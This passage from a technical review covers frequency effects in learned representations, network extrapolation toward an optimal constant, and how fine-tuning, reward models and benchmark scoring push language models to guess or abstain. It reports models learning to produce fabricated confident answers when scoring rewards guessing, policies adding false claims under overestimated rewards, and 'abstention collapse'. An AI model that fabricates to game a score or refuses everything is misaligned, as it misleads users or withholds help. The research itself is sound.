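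How finely a network represents a fact seems to depend more on how many times the fact appears in training than on its share of the data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single linear map could replace a model's step from a subject to an answer, such as from Miles Davis to the trumpet. The maps became reliable once the subjects and answers of a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. For the OLMo models, whether this happened early or late in training made little difference. A fixed capacity shared among facts would tie precision to a fact's share of the data, so a threshold in absolute counts fits gradual learning better. However, a linear map is only one way to store a fact. OLMo 7B named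 a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, even though such pairs had appeared together only about 21 times on average and the linear method worked for just 44% of them.

The evidence on numbers is the closest to the experiments with money, and it is mixed. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that models from three families space numbers roughly logarithmically, so 10 and 20 lie about as far apart as 100 and 200. This spacing alone cannot show whether a capacity limit is involved. It is consistent with finer coding of common values, since small numbers are more common in text, but *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) derives the same spacing for a code of fixed resolution if a number's frequency is inversely proportional to its size. Cacioli's preregistered prediction that precision would fall with size failed overall, and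 for numbers it held in only one of three models. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) reports that the internal states for frequent numbers vary more from one context to another. How well a model can tell two numbers apart depends on their spacing relative to this variation, so common numbers need not be easier to distinguish.

Tools for inspecting networks can have a frequency bias of their own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal states into a fixed number of features. More common concepts were much more likely to have a feature, and larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts. The autoencoders were trained on data much like the language model's, so missing features may reflect the limits of the autoencoders rather than what the model represents.

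### Gradient training against a limited code

Both accounts predict finer representation of common features, but they disagree about what would change it.

More training closes the gap in the linear example, whereas the 2.66-bit code in the previous section never allocates any bits to the third feature. In practice, closing the gap can take a very long time, because a component with a thousandth of the variance takes a thousand times as long to learn. The gap can also survive unlimited training if the inputs are noisy. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) analyse a linear classifier for classes with frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With their noise level, the three weights end at 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62. The rarer classes get smaller weights because that minimises the average error, so this part of the gap is not caused by slow learning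 or a lack of capacity.

Changing the optimiser can also remove most of the early gap. Vasudeva and colleagues compare ordinary gradient descent with a spectral version, which sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient to 1 before each step. Every component then grows at the same speed until it reaches its final value. Both methods reach the same final weights in this model, but the spectral one learns the rare classes much sooner. Muon is a practical optimiser of this type. In image experiments where each common class had 20 times as many examples as each rare class, it did better on the rare classes, especially early in training, and about equally well on the common ones. The network and data stayed the same, so a capacity limit cannot explain the difference.

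The simple equation is also limited in how far it applies to language models, because their standard optimiser, Adam, does not follow the plain gradient. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) notes that ordinary gradient descent makes slow progress on rare words and that Adam avoids this problem. However, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that a gap between common and rare items persisted with Adam in an artificial knowledge task. Adam may greatly narrow the gap without closing it.

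More parameters help a code with limited capacity if they increase that capacity. In the linear theory, widening the inner layers does not change the growth equation. Larger language models learn more about rare things. The OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area, while the 13-billion model learned it after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. Chan and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of capacity. But their 163-million-parameter model learned the task once practice questions made up 0.1% of its training data, though it may have memorised some of the answers because the test used the same countries. The larger models may simply need fewer examples, as the thresholds of Merullo and colleagues also suggest.

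Reweighting the loss distinguishes the two accounts most clearly. Suppose errors in the third feature count a hundred times as much as before, while the limited code still has 2.66 bits.

| Variance | Bits, equal weights | Bits, third feature × 100 | Learned at time 10, equal weights | Learned at time 10, third feature × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
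| 0.01 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The limited code can represent the third feature only by taking bits from the other two, which leaves the second with none. Gradient descent learns the third feature a hundred times faster without affecting the other two. Real networks share weights between features, so some interference is likely, but a network with spare capacity should be able to reduce it with further training. Resampling the data changes the average gradient in the same way as reweighting the examples, so the experiments of Chan and colleagues support the claim that frequency controls what a network learns first. A full test would also have to measure how much accuracy on the common items falls.

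The accounts also differ on inputs outside the training data. The optimal limited code gives no precision to values outside its known range. In the linear network, a component that never varies in training has λ = 0, so its weight never changes. If the weight started at zero, the network ignores the component and can't distinguish options that differ only in that component. If the weight started at a random value, the network's response to the component is arbitrary, like the third weight in the egg example. The same thing happens with word vectors. Papadimitriou and Prince point out that a word's input vector receives no gradient from a batch of text that doesn't contain the word.

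Architecture also affects what a network learns, as the leftover preference for horizontal and vertical lines showed, and so does the optimiser. Vasudeva and colleagues found that as a classifier's training loss approaches zero, each of three optimisers approaches the solution with the widest margin under a different measure of distance. These solutions differ, so classifiers that all fit the training data can disagree on other inputs.

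### Trained networks that behave as if limited

A network with ample capacity can still end up looking like a limited code. One cause is regularisation, usually a penalty on the squares of the weights. Take one component of a two-layer network, with weights a and b whose product is σ, and add a penalty of (w/2)(a² + b²). The cheapest way to reach a given σ is to make a and b equal, which costs wσ. Training then minimises

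λ(1 − σ)²/2 + wσ

The solution is σ = 1 − w/λ if λ is greater than w, and zero otherwise. With w = 0.05, the three components end at 0.95, 0.50 and 0, however long training lasts. These values equal the shares of each feature's variance that the limited code captures at a water level of 0.05. But the penalty applies to each weight separately, whereas the features in the code share a limited capacity. If errors in the third component count a hundred times as much, its weight rises to 0.95 and the other weights don't change.

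(A penalty also makes unseen components more predictable. With λ = 0, it gradually shrinks a random starting weight to zero, so the network ignores the component instead of responding to it arbitrarily.)

Early stopping has a similar effect. A one-layer network stopped at time T has learned most of each component whose variance is well above 1/T and little of those well below it. With more layers and small starting weights, the boundary is sharper, so only a few directions pass through the network (a low-rank bias). At time 10, the two-layer network in the first table passes on one component almost perfectly and the other two hardly at all. Benjamin and colleagues expect networks in this regime to begin with a low-dimensional representation of the world and add dimensions in order of variance and importance. Early-stopped networks are easy to confuse with networks that have a narrow bottleneck,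 but only the early-stopped ones gain the missing dimensions with more training.

*Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) likewise argues that whether such codes persist depends on structural constraints. In the linear model, the gap between common and rare features eventually fades unless something stops or limits the learning of the rare ones.

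### Applying the result to learned reward

Neither Benjamin and colleagues nor the later studies described here tested a learned reward, so the extension to reward models rests on an analogy. The analogy is close because a reward head trained on fixed hidden states is a one-layer linear network, apart from its loss. The relevant variance is the variance of a feature's difference between the two responses in a pair, because only this difference affects the comparison.

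Suppose three features each truly add 2 points to a response, and the differences between responses in these features have variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. With a squared-error loss and weights that start at zero, the head adds 2.00, 1.26 and 0.19 points for them at time 10. A flaw as rare as the third feature that should subtract 2 points would subtract only 0.19. The model would therefore score responses with rare merits too low and those with rare flaws too high. It would also give nearly the same score to responses that differ only in such features, so its scores would be coarse in the sense of the first section. If the head started from random weights, the scores would also be unreliable, because the weight on the third feature would keep 90% of its starting value at time 10.

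The Bradley-Terry loss could slow the learning of rare features further, because its gradient on a pair is close to zero once the chosen response scores several points above the rejected one. If a rare desirable feature appears mostly in responses that also have a common one, the common feature soon produces that gap in score, and the weight on the rare feature almost stops growing long before it reaches its true value.

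## Classifiers whose predictions return to an average on strange inputs

A network trained by gradient descent learns little about features that hardly vary in its training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that when an input consists mostly of such features, the network's output often approaches the output that would be best if the network had no access to the input.

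They call this output the optimal constant solution. It is the single prediction c with the lowest average loss over the training labels y₁ to y_N:

c* = the c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

The constant depends on the loss L. For squared error, it is the average training label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities, it is each class's share of the training labels, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. With the Gaussian likelihood, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the constant is the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels together. This standard deviation is usually much larger than the one the network predicts for a familiar input.

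### Distance from the data and from the constant

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions: photographs with added noise, sketches of objects seen only in photographs, skin images from another country, and product reviews by other users. To measure how strange a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The "OOD score" is the average probability this classifier gave to the right answer on the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets look alike and 1 when they are perfectly distinguishable. They measured how far predictions were from the constant using KL divergence, or squared difference when the outputs were rewards.

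The distance fell as the OOD score rose for all three losses, in both convolutional networks and a transformer. Shrinking outputs could explain the cross-entropy result, since scores near zero give nearly equal probabilities. They would not explain the Gaussian result, because networks trained with that loss predicted a larger spread on stranger inputs.

Both measures have weaknesses, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge. A test set containing only red cars gets a high OOD score even if the network classifies red cars well. The distances are comparable only between test sets with a similar mix of labels. The evidence on transformers is limited to one small language model, DistilBERT, on Amazon reviews. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews from the shifted set. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could by itself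 bring the predictions closer to the constant.

A prediction near the constant is too low for good options and too high for bad ones, and different inputs get nearly the same prediction. The predictions need not vary arbitrarily between training runs, since every run has the same constant to return to. But the error bars over five runs cover only the average distance, so they do not show whether the runs agree about individual inputs.

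### How the features shrink

Each layer of a network multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights, adds bias terms that do not depend on the input, and applies a nonlinear function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along them. The features of a strange input lie partly along other directions, so the multiplication gives a smaller vector. The next layers can shrink it further, until the bias terms account for most of the output.

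For example, suppose a network's last layer multiplies the first of three features by 1.5 and adds a bias of 3. Two equally common kinds of familiar input have features (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), with labels 6 and 0. The network predicts both correctly, and the constant prediction that minimizes squared error is 3. A strange input with features (0.4, 1.4, 1.4) has about the same length but points in another direction. The network outputs 3.6 for it, close to that constant.

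Kang and colleagues checked each step on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the features lined up less with the main directions of the weights, and the signal in the later layers shrank. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, leaving only the bias terms, the output was close to the optimal constant. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

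This last finding is not a mathematical necessity. If the last layer computes u · h + b and minimises squared error, training ends with the average prediction equal to the average label, so

b = (average label) − u · (average h)

The bias equals the optimal constant only if the second term is zero, as in the example. ReLU features are never negative, so they rarely average to zero.

Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler case, a ReLU network that separates two classes, with no bias terms, an exponential loss and inputs of length at most 1. The network is homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights by a number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. It is trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), and it is deeper and wider than a network that already fits the data. Under these assumptions, each layer has a single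 direction that matters. If the features of strange inputs have only a small component along that direction in at least one layer, the final output is small, up to a term that depends on the depth.

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that strange inputs miss this direction because training never adjusted the network to such inputs, but the theorem does not prove this. In a separate result, for a network with a bias in the last layer, the training examples nearest the decision boundary determine that bias. The bias therefore approximates the optimal constant only if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the full training set.

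### Abstaining for a reward

Kang and colleagues used this tendency to make an agent cautious. The agent sees an image from one of ten classes and either names a class or abstains. It earns +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network trained with squared error predicts the reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. With equally common classes, the optimal constant for naming any given class is

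0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

and for abstaining it is 0. An agent whose predictions have returned to the constant therefore abstains.

A prediction can become negative even if it returns only partway to the average of −3.5. Suppose the network would predict +1 for the right class on a familiar image, and keeps only a share s of that signal on a strange one. The prediction is then s − 3.5(1 − s) = 4.5s − 3.5, which is negative when s is below about 0.78.

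A standard classifier predicts which action is best, and abstaining is never the best action when the label is known. On strange images, its predictions return to a constant that gives 10% to each class and 0% to abstaining, so it still picks a class. In tests on four datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the images became stranger, while the classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor earned much more on strange ones.

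The reward predictor does not need to recognise the images better than a classifier to have this advantage. A classifier with a rule to abstain whenever its top probability is below 0.8, the break-even point for these rewards, would also abstain when its predictions returned to their constant. The agent's caution also depends on the penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer is c, the constant for naming a class is 0.1 − 0.9c, which is negative only when c exceeds 1/9. With a penalty of 0.1, it would be +0.01, and the agent would keep guessing on images that it could not recognise at all.

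### Outputs that grow without bound

Other networks move away from the constant. Consider a network with one input and three ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

The network matches x² exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Above 2, all three units are active and the network computes 5x − 6. At x = 100 it outputs 494, although the average of x² from 0 to 3 is 3. The true square is 10,000, so 494 is far too low. But if the true function had levelled off at 9 beyond x = 3, the training data would have been the same and 494 would have been far too high.

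Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that for two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error, in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, the output approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. The deviation in slope shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions were almost perfectly straight immediately outside the training range. Such predictions are accurate if the target is linear and the training data cover every direction. When one input had been constant throughout training, the networks made large errors even on linear targets.

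ReLU classifiers become overconfident far from their training data because their scores become linear there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiply an input x by a growing factor α. Once α is large enough, the score of each class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, with vₖ and aₖ fixed. The gaps between the scores then grow in proportion to α, and the probability of the top class approaches 1. For a typical image of random noise, a factor of 1.5 was enough to bring a network trained on digits to 99.9% confidence, and the factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

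Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so this proof does not apply directly to images. The digit network's average confidence was 46% on unscaled noise and 99% on real digits. The CIFAR-10 network's was 83% on noise and 95% on real photographs. Both drops are in the direction Kang and colleagues describe, but 83% is far above the 10% of the optimal constant. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise back to the permitted brightness, almost all of it still got more than 95% confidence. When they adjusted noise images to maximise confidence, the average rose to 99.9% or more on each of the four datasets in their comparison.

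Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Adversarial digits, altered slightly to mislead the classifier, produced larger features than ordinary digits and predictions further from the constant. The second exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding noisy pixels moved them away, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

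### Size, direction and normalisation

Shrinking features and linear growth can occur in the same network. A ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output when its input doubles, and Kang and colleagues avoid this in their theorem by limiting the length of the inputs. In the three-feature example, multiplying the strange input by 10 gives (4, 14, 14) and an output of 9, above both familiar outputs. The output depends on the size of the input's component along the learned directions. An unfamiliar pattern of ordinary size usually has a small component along them. Scaling the input up makes that component larger, and an adversary looks for changes that do the same.

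Whether predictions return to a constant also depends on the network's design. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) expect unlimited growth in networks that predict an unbounded number without normalisation, and a return to the optimal constant where there are many inputs and the outputs are probabilities or normalisation limits the features. Their own experiments use a single input. Of 15 networks trained on x² with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, 14 also grew without limit in both directions. A network of sigmoid units, which have a maximum output, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The average label over its training range, from −3 to 3, was 3, so a bounded output can settle far from the optimal constant.

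Layer normalisation bounds the output in a similar way. It shifts and rescales a vector of features to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the three-unit network above, the features at any x above 2 are (x, x − 1, x − 2), which always normalise to (1.22, 0, −1.22). The output is therefore the same at 100 as at 1,000, but its value depends on the weights and need not equal the average label. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in infinitely wide networks one such layer keeps the expected output (the average over random starting weights) within a fixed bound at any distance from the data. Without one, some datasets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

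| Strange input | Likely output |
|---|---|
| Much larger than the training inputs; no normalisation, unbounded output | Grows roughly linearly |
| Much larger; normalised features or sigmoid units | Levels off, perhaps far from the average |
| Ordinary size, unfamiliar pattern, many input dimensions | Moves towards the optimal constant |
| Chosen to raise the output, or similar to a learned feature | Moves away from the optimal constant |

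### Compared with a noisy observer

An observer's best estimate from a noisy signal also moves towards an average. In the earlier example, amounts averaged $10 and a signal of $14 led to an estimate of $12. If the noise variance rises from 4 to 36, the estimate falls to $10.40. The average amount is also the constant guess that minimizes expected squared error, so a weaker signal moves both the observer's estimate and the network's output closer to the optimal constant.

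The observer, however, needs to know that the noise has increased. The networks of Kang and colleagues have no estimate of noise, and their signal shrinks only because the features align poorly with the learned directions. The two accounts differ on the noisy faces. Scattered pixels destroy information about a person's age, so a good observer's estimate would move towards the average age, but the network's predictions moved away from it.

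Some networks behave more like the observer. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studies transformers that learn small tasks from examples in the prompt. They behave mainly like one of two Bayesian predictors, which combine the examples with a prior over either the training tasks or the full range of possible tasks. Combining evidence with a prior lowers the training loss on such tasks, whereas an image classifier's training loss does not depend on how it handles images unlike its training data.

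### What later studies add for transformers

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers to continue a polynomial from example points. The coefficients ranged from −1 to 1 in training, so the average label was 0. On inputs far outside the training range, the predictions levelled off at either a high or a low limit rather than returning to the average.

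Part of the cause is the normalisation just before a transformer's output layer. Naim and colleagues prove that this step bounds the output for any input, whereas normalisation only inside the layers does not. But when they trained a model without the final step, it failed in much the same way. With coefficients up to 10, its average squared error on straight lines was 36, compared with 27 for the standard model. Both models' errors were almost zero in training conditions.

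The same bound applies to a reward model whose head takes a normalised hidden state as input, though it can be very loose. With 4,096 entries and the usual scaling, the state has a length of about 64. If the reward head's weights have a length of 0.5, scores can range from −32 to 32. A strange response could therefore score far above every familiar one and still be within the bound.

For a language model that predicts the next word, the optimal constant prediction is the frequency of each word (or word fragment) in the training text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that less confident predictions are closer to these frequencies, and identifies neurons that push the output towards or away from them. This looks like the same default, but the paper compares predictions by confidence, not by how unfamiliar the text is. Part of the pattern is also automatic, because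 a prediction that puts nearly all its probability on one word is usually far from a broad distribution. A fine-tuned model may also keep a default from its earlier training.

The evidence on much larger models concerns their hidden states. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and about 70 billion parameters. Fewer entries of the last hidden state carried most of its squared length on harder mathematics problems, questions with more answer options, and prompts that contradict what the model has learned. They attribute this to unfamiliarity. In a small transformer that they trained themselves, the hidden states for familiar examples first became more concentrated during training and then spread out again.

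This fits the idea that strange inputs use fewer of the learned directions. But the measure is a share of the total, so it stays the same if the whole vector shrinks and can't show whether the features lose length. Harder prompts are also not necessarily further from the training data, and adding answer options makes a prompt longer as well as harder. Neither this study nor the one by Naim and colleagues repeats Kang and colleagues' measurements on a large transformer.

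### The constant for a reward model

A reward model trained on comparisons has no single best constant score. If it gives both responses the same score regardless of the input, the Bradley-Terry loss is ln 2, about 0.69, whatever that score is. The loss therefore does not determine where a strange response would rank if the model could extract no information from it.

Suppose the head computes u · h + b, with b = 0, and the two egg answers from the first section score 1.5 and 0.5. A strange response for which u · h has shrunk to 0 scores b, which is below both. Another training run could end with u · h lower by 2 for both egg answers. They would then score −0.5 and −1.5, with the same loss on every comparison between them, but the strange response would score above both. The reward predictor of Kang and colleagues returned to −3.5 for naming a class because it had learned from actual rewards.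 A model trained only on comparisons could return to a constant that places a strange response above good answers or below bad ones.

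## What language models answer and reward when they lack the knowledge

A language model brings knowledge from pretraining into fine-tuning, so it fits some of the new examples easily and others hardly at all. This changes the answer it falls back on. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned models and then asked them questions beyond their knowledge. The answers moved towards the labels that unfamiliar examples had carried in fine-tuning, rather than the average label of all the data. (Katie Kang also led the study of strange images in the previous section.)

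The experiments used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and two question sets, MMLU and TriviaQA. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and TriviaQA asks for short answers. The test questions came from the same sets as the fine-tuning questions, so their format was familiar, but whether the model had the knowledge to answer them varied.

### How unfamiliarity sets the default

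Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a question was by giving it to the pretrained model with a few solved examples. On MMLU, the score was −ln of the probability that the model gave to the right letter. They counted a question as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, which means a probability below about 70%. On TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. Both cut-offs include questions on which the model clearly has some knowledge, such as an MMLU question where it gives the right letter a 60% probability.

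Fine-tuning can easily connect a familiar question to its answer, because the hidden state already encodes the link. For an unfamiliar question, that link is missing, and the model would have to memorise the label. It can reduce the loss more easily by learning which labels unfamiliar questions tend to have. Kang and colleagues call the best such prediction an intelligent "blind guess". It is the optimal constant solution from the previous section, computed only on the unfamiliar examples.

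Suppose half the fine-tuning questions are familiar, with right answers spread evenly over A to D, and half are unfamiliar, with right answers split evenly between B and C. Overall, B and C each make up 37.5% of the labels, and A and D each make up 12.5%. Predicting those shares on an unfamiliar question gives a loss of −ln 0.375 = 0.98, while predicting 50% B and 50% C gives a loss of 0.69. Training therefore favours a separate default for unfamiliar questions, provided the hidden state carries some sign that a question is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues did not measure this sign directly, but they cite earlier evidence that models' internal states partly reflect their uncertainty.

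### Supervised answers

The MMLU experiment followed this example. One model learned from data in which all four letters were equally common as answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The other learned from data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were only B or C. Both models tended to predict the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C.

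Kang and colleagues used TriviaQA for a cleaner test of whether models fall back on the average of all their training data. They trained one model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. A second model saw the same number of "I don't know" labels, but spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions. The first model said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar, while the second said it at about the same rate regardless of familiarity. A third model, trained on the true answer to every question, gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. It had learned to produce something that looked like an answer even when it could not learn the correct one.

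Fine-tuning a model on the facts it lacks may not be a good remedy. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews evidence that models learn new facts more slowly than facts consistent with what they already know, and that the new facts, once learned, can increase errors about old ones.

### Rewards for guessing and abstaining

Reinforcement learning has no target answers, so the default depends on the rewards. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the probability of being right is p, an answer is worth

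2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

on average. A blind guess among four options has p = 0.25 and is worth −1.75. In one version of the experiment, abstaining also earned −3, so guessing was better. In the other, abstaining earned 0, so guessing was worse. On unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed at random in the first version and abstained in the second.

The same formula gives the confidence above which a model should answer. This threshold is 60% when abstaining earns 0. When abstaining earns −3, any chance of being right justifies an answer. A blind guess in TriviaQA is almost never right, so its expected reward is only slightly above −3, but the models trained with this reward still guessed.

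How often a policy abstains before reinforcement learning may also matter. Kang and colleagues first trained the MMLU model to abstain half the time and the TriviaQA model to abstain 40% of the time, so both answers and abstentions occurred often enough to be rewarded during reinforcement learning. A policy that never abstains can't learn that abstaining is rewarded.

### Reward models that cannot check an answer

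Kang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They used two versions of the training data. Half the familiar examples were correct in both, but the unfamiliar examples were all correct in the first version and all incorrect in the second. As test answers became less familiar, the predicted reward moved towards 1 with the first version and towards 0 with the second, whether or not the answers were right.

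The resulting values are biased, and the training data determine the direction of the bias. The values are also coarse, because right and wrong answers to unfamiliar questions get nearly the same reward. The experiment does not show whether the values vary arbitrarily, because the published error bars measure variation across test questions, not across training runs.

These reward models learned from absolute labels, which give them a definite default. A model trained on comparisons has to learn which kind of response is preferred when it can't check the content. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, cites evidence that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If they do, a reward model could learn to score an invented detail above "I'm not sure" on the topics its training data covers least. This extrapolates from Kang and colleagues' result,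 because they did not train on comparisons.

### Conservative reward models

Kang and colleagues then used reward models to train policies that write biographies and summarise the plots of books and films. Each true claim in a response scored +2 and each false claim −3. They expected overestimated rewards to do more harm than underestimated ones, because a policy trained on overestimates learns to add false claims.

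An invented example shows why the difference can be large. Suppose a model could make ten claims about an obscure person, two of them true, and that each true claim included earns 2 points while each false one loses 3. Including all ten earns 2 × 2 − 8 × 3 = −20, including none earns 0, and including only the true ones earns 4. A reward model that scores every unfamiliar claim as true leads the policy to include all ten, which is 24 points below the best result. If the reward model instead scores every unfamiliar claim as false, the policy includes none and falls only 4 points short. Including a false claim loses about as many points as omitting a true one, but most of the claims a model can make about an unfamiliar subject are false.

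To avoid overestimates, Kang and colleagues arranged for the reward model's unfamiliar examples to have mostly low rewards:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies or summaries.
2. They sampled responses from it.
3. FActScore, an automated pipeline, split each response into facts and checked them against retrieved text.
4. They trained a reward model, also based on Llama 2 7B, on the results.

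The model that writes the responses and the reward model share the same pretrained knowledge, so when the reward model can't check a claim, the claim is probably wrong and its label is usually low. For comparison, a standard reward model was trained on responses by GPT-3.5, a larger model from OpenAI. GPT-3.5 can state true facts that Llama 2 7B can't verify, so the standard reward model learns that claims it can't check are often true.

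This is a form of pessimism (lowering the value of an option when the estimate is uncertain), but it comes from the choice of training data and needs no explicit measure of uncertainty. It does require checked facts, but each reward model used 10,000 labelled examples, far fewer than reinforcement learning would need if FActScore graded every attempt.

On unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward and the conservative one did not. The policies differed accordingly:

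| Share of facts that were true | Supervised training only | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The policy trained with the conservative reward model generated about as many true facts as the one trained with the standard reward model, and far fewer false ones. When prompted about the film *The Whales of August*, the supervised model placed two elderly sisters in a fictional town called Eastport, while the conservative policy wrote only that they live together in Maine.

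Part of the improvement, however, could come from a closer match between the text the reward model learned from and the text it scored, rather than from less overestimation. The conservative reward model learned from text by Llama 2 7B and scored text by another version of the same model. The standard one learned from GPT-3.5's text, which may differ in style as well as in knowledge. A stricter test would train both reward models on the same model's responses and change only the labels of unfamiliar claims, as the short-answer experiments did. Kang and colleagues also do not determine what happens when a model partly knows a subject, which is probably the usual case.

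### Benchmarks that reward a guess

Kang and colleagues chose their rewards to make a point, but ordinary benchmarks reward answers in a similar way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their argument appeared in *Nature* in 2026, with new experiments, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

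Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small p is. This scoring rule is Kang and colleagues' first reward function on a different scale. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gave even slight credit for admitting uncertainty.

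Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the results were:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it would score lower if a correct answer earned +2, a wrong answer −3 and an abstention 0. It would average −1.89, compared with −0.30 for GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

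Scoring models by accuracy can also discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its average score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

The argument about incentives is sound for any benchmark scored this way. But Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules, so it is hard to tell how much of today's guessing the benchmarks caused. They also describe a source of error in pretraining. In a simplified setting, if a pretrained model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, its error rate on arbitrary facts must be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays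 wrong. Changing the benchmarks would not remove this source of error.

### Training models to abstain

Later studies did change the reward in training. *TruthRL*, a 2025 paper, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining by expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If C of the n replies are right and W are wrong, the average is (C − W)/n. An abstention scores (W − C)/n above that average, so training reinforces it when wrong answers outnumber right ones. A reward that treated abstentions and wrong answers alike would give abstaining no advantage over a wrong answer.

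In *TruthRL*'s experiments, abstention rose on questions where every sampled reply was wrong or an abstention, and fell where at least one was right. This supports Kang and colleagues' claim that the reward determines what a model does when it lacks the knowledge. The 2026 paper *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

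A fixed reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain on everything. Every reply in a group then earns 0, so no reply beats the average and learning stops. *KARL* (2026) calls this "abstention collapse". *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining with how consistent the model's sampled answers are. This method beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets.

The learned behaviour can also break when the wording of the prompt changes. In an experiment similar to Kang and colleagues' relabelling, Moon (2026, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, which had not appeared in training, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered 93% or more.

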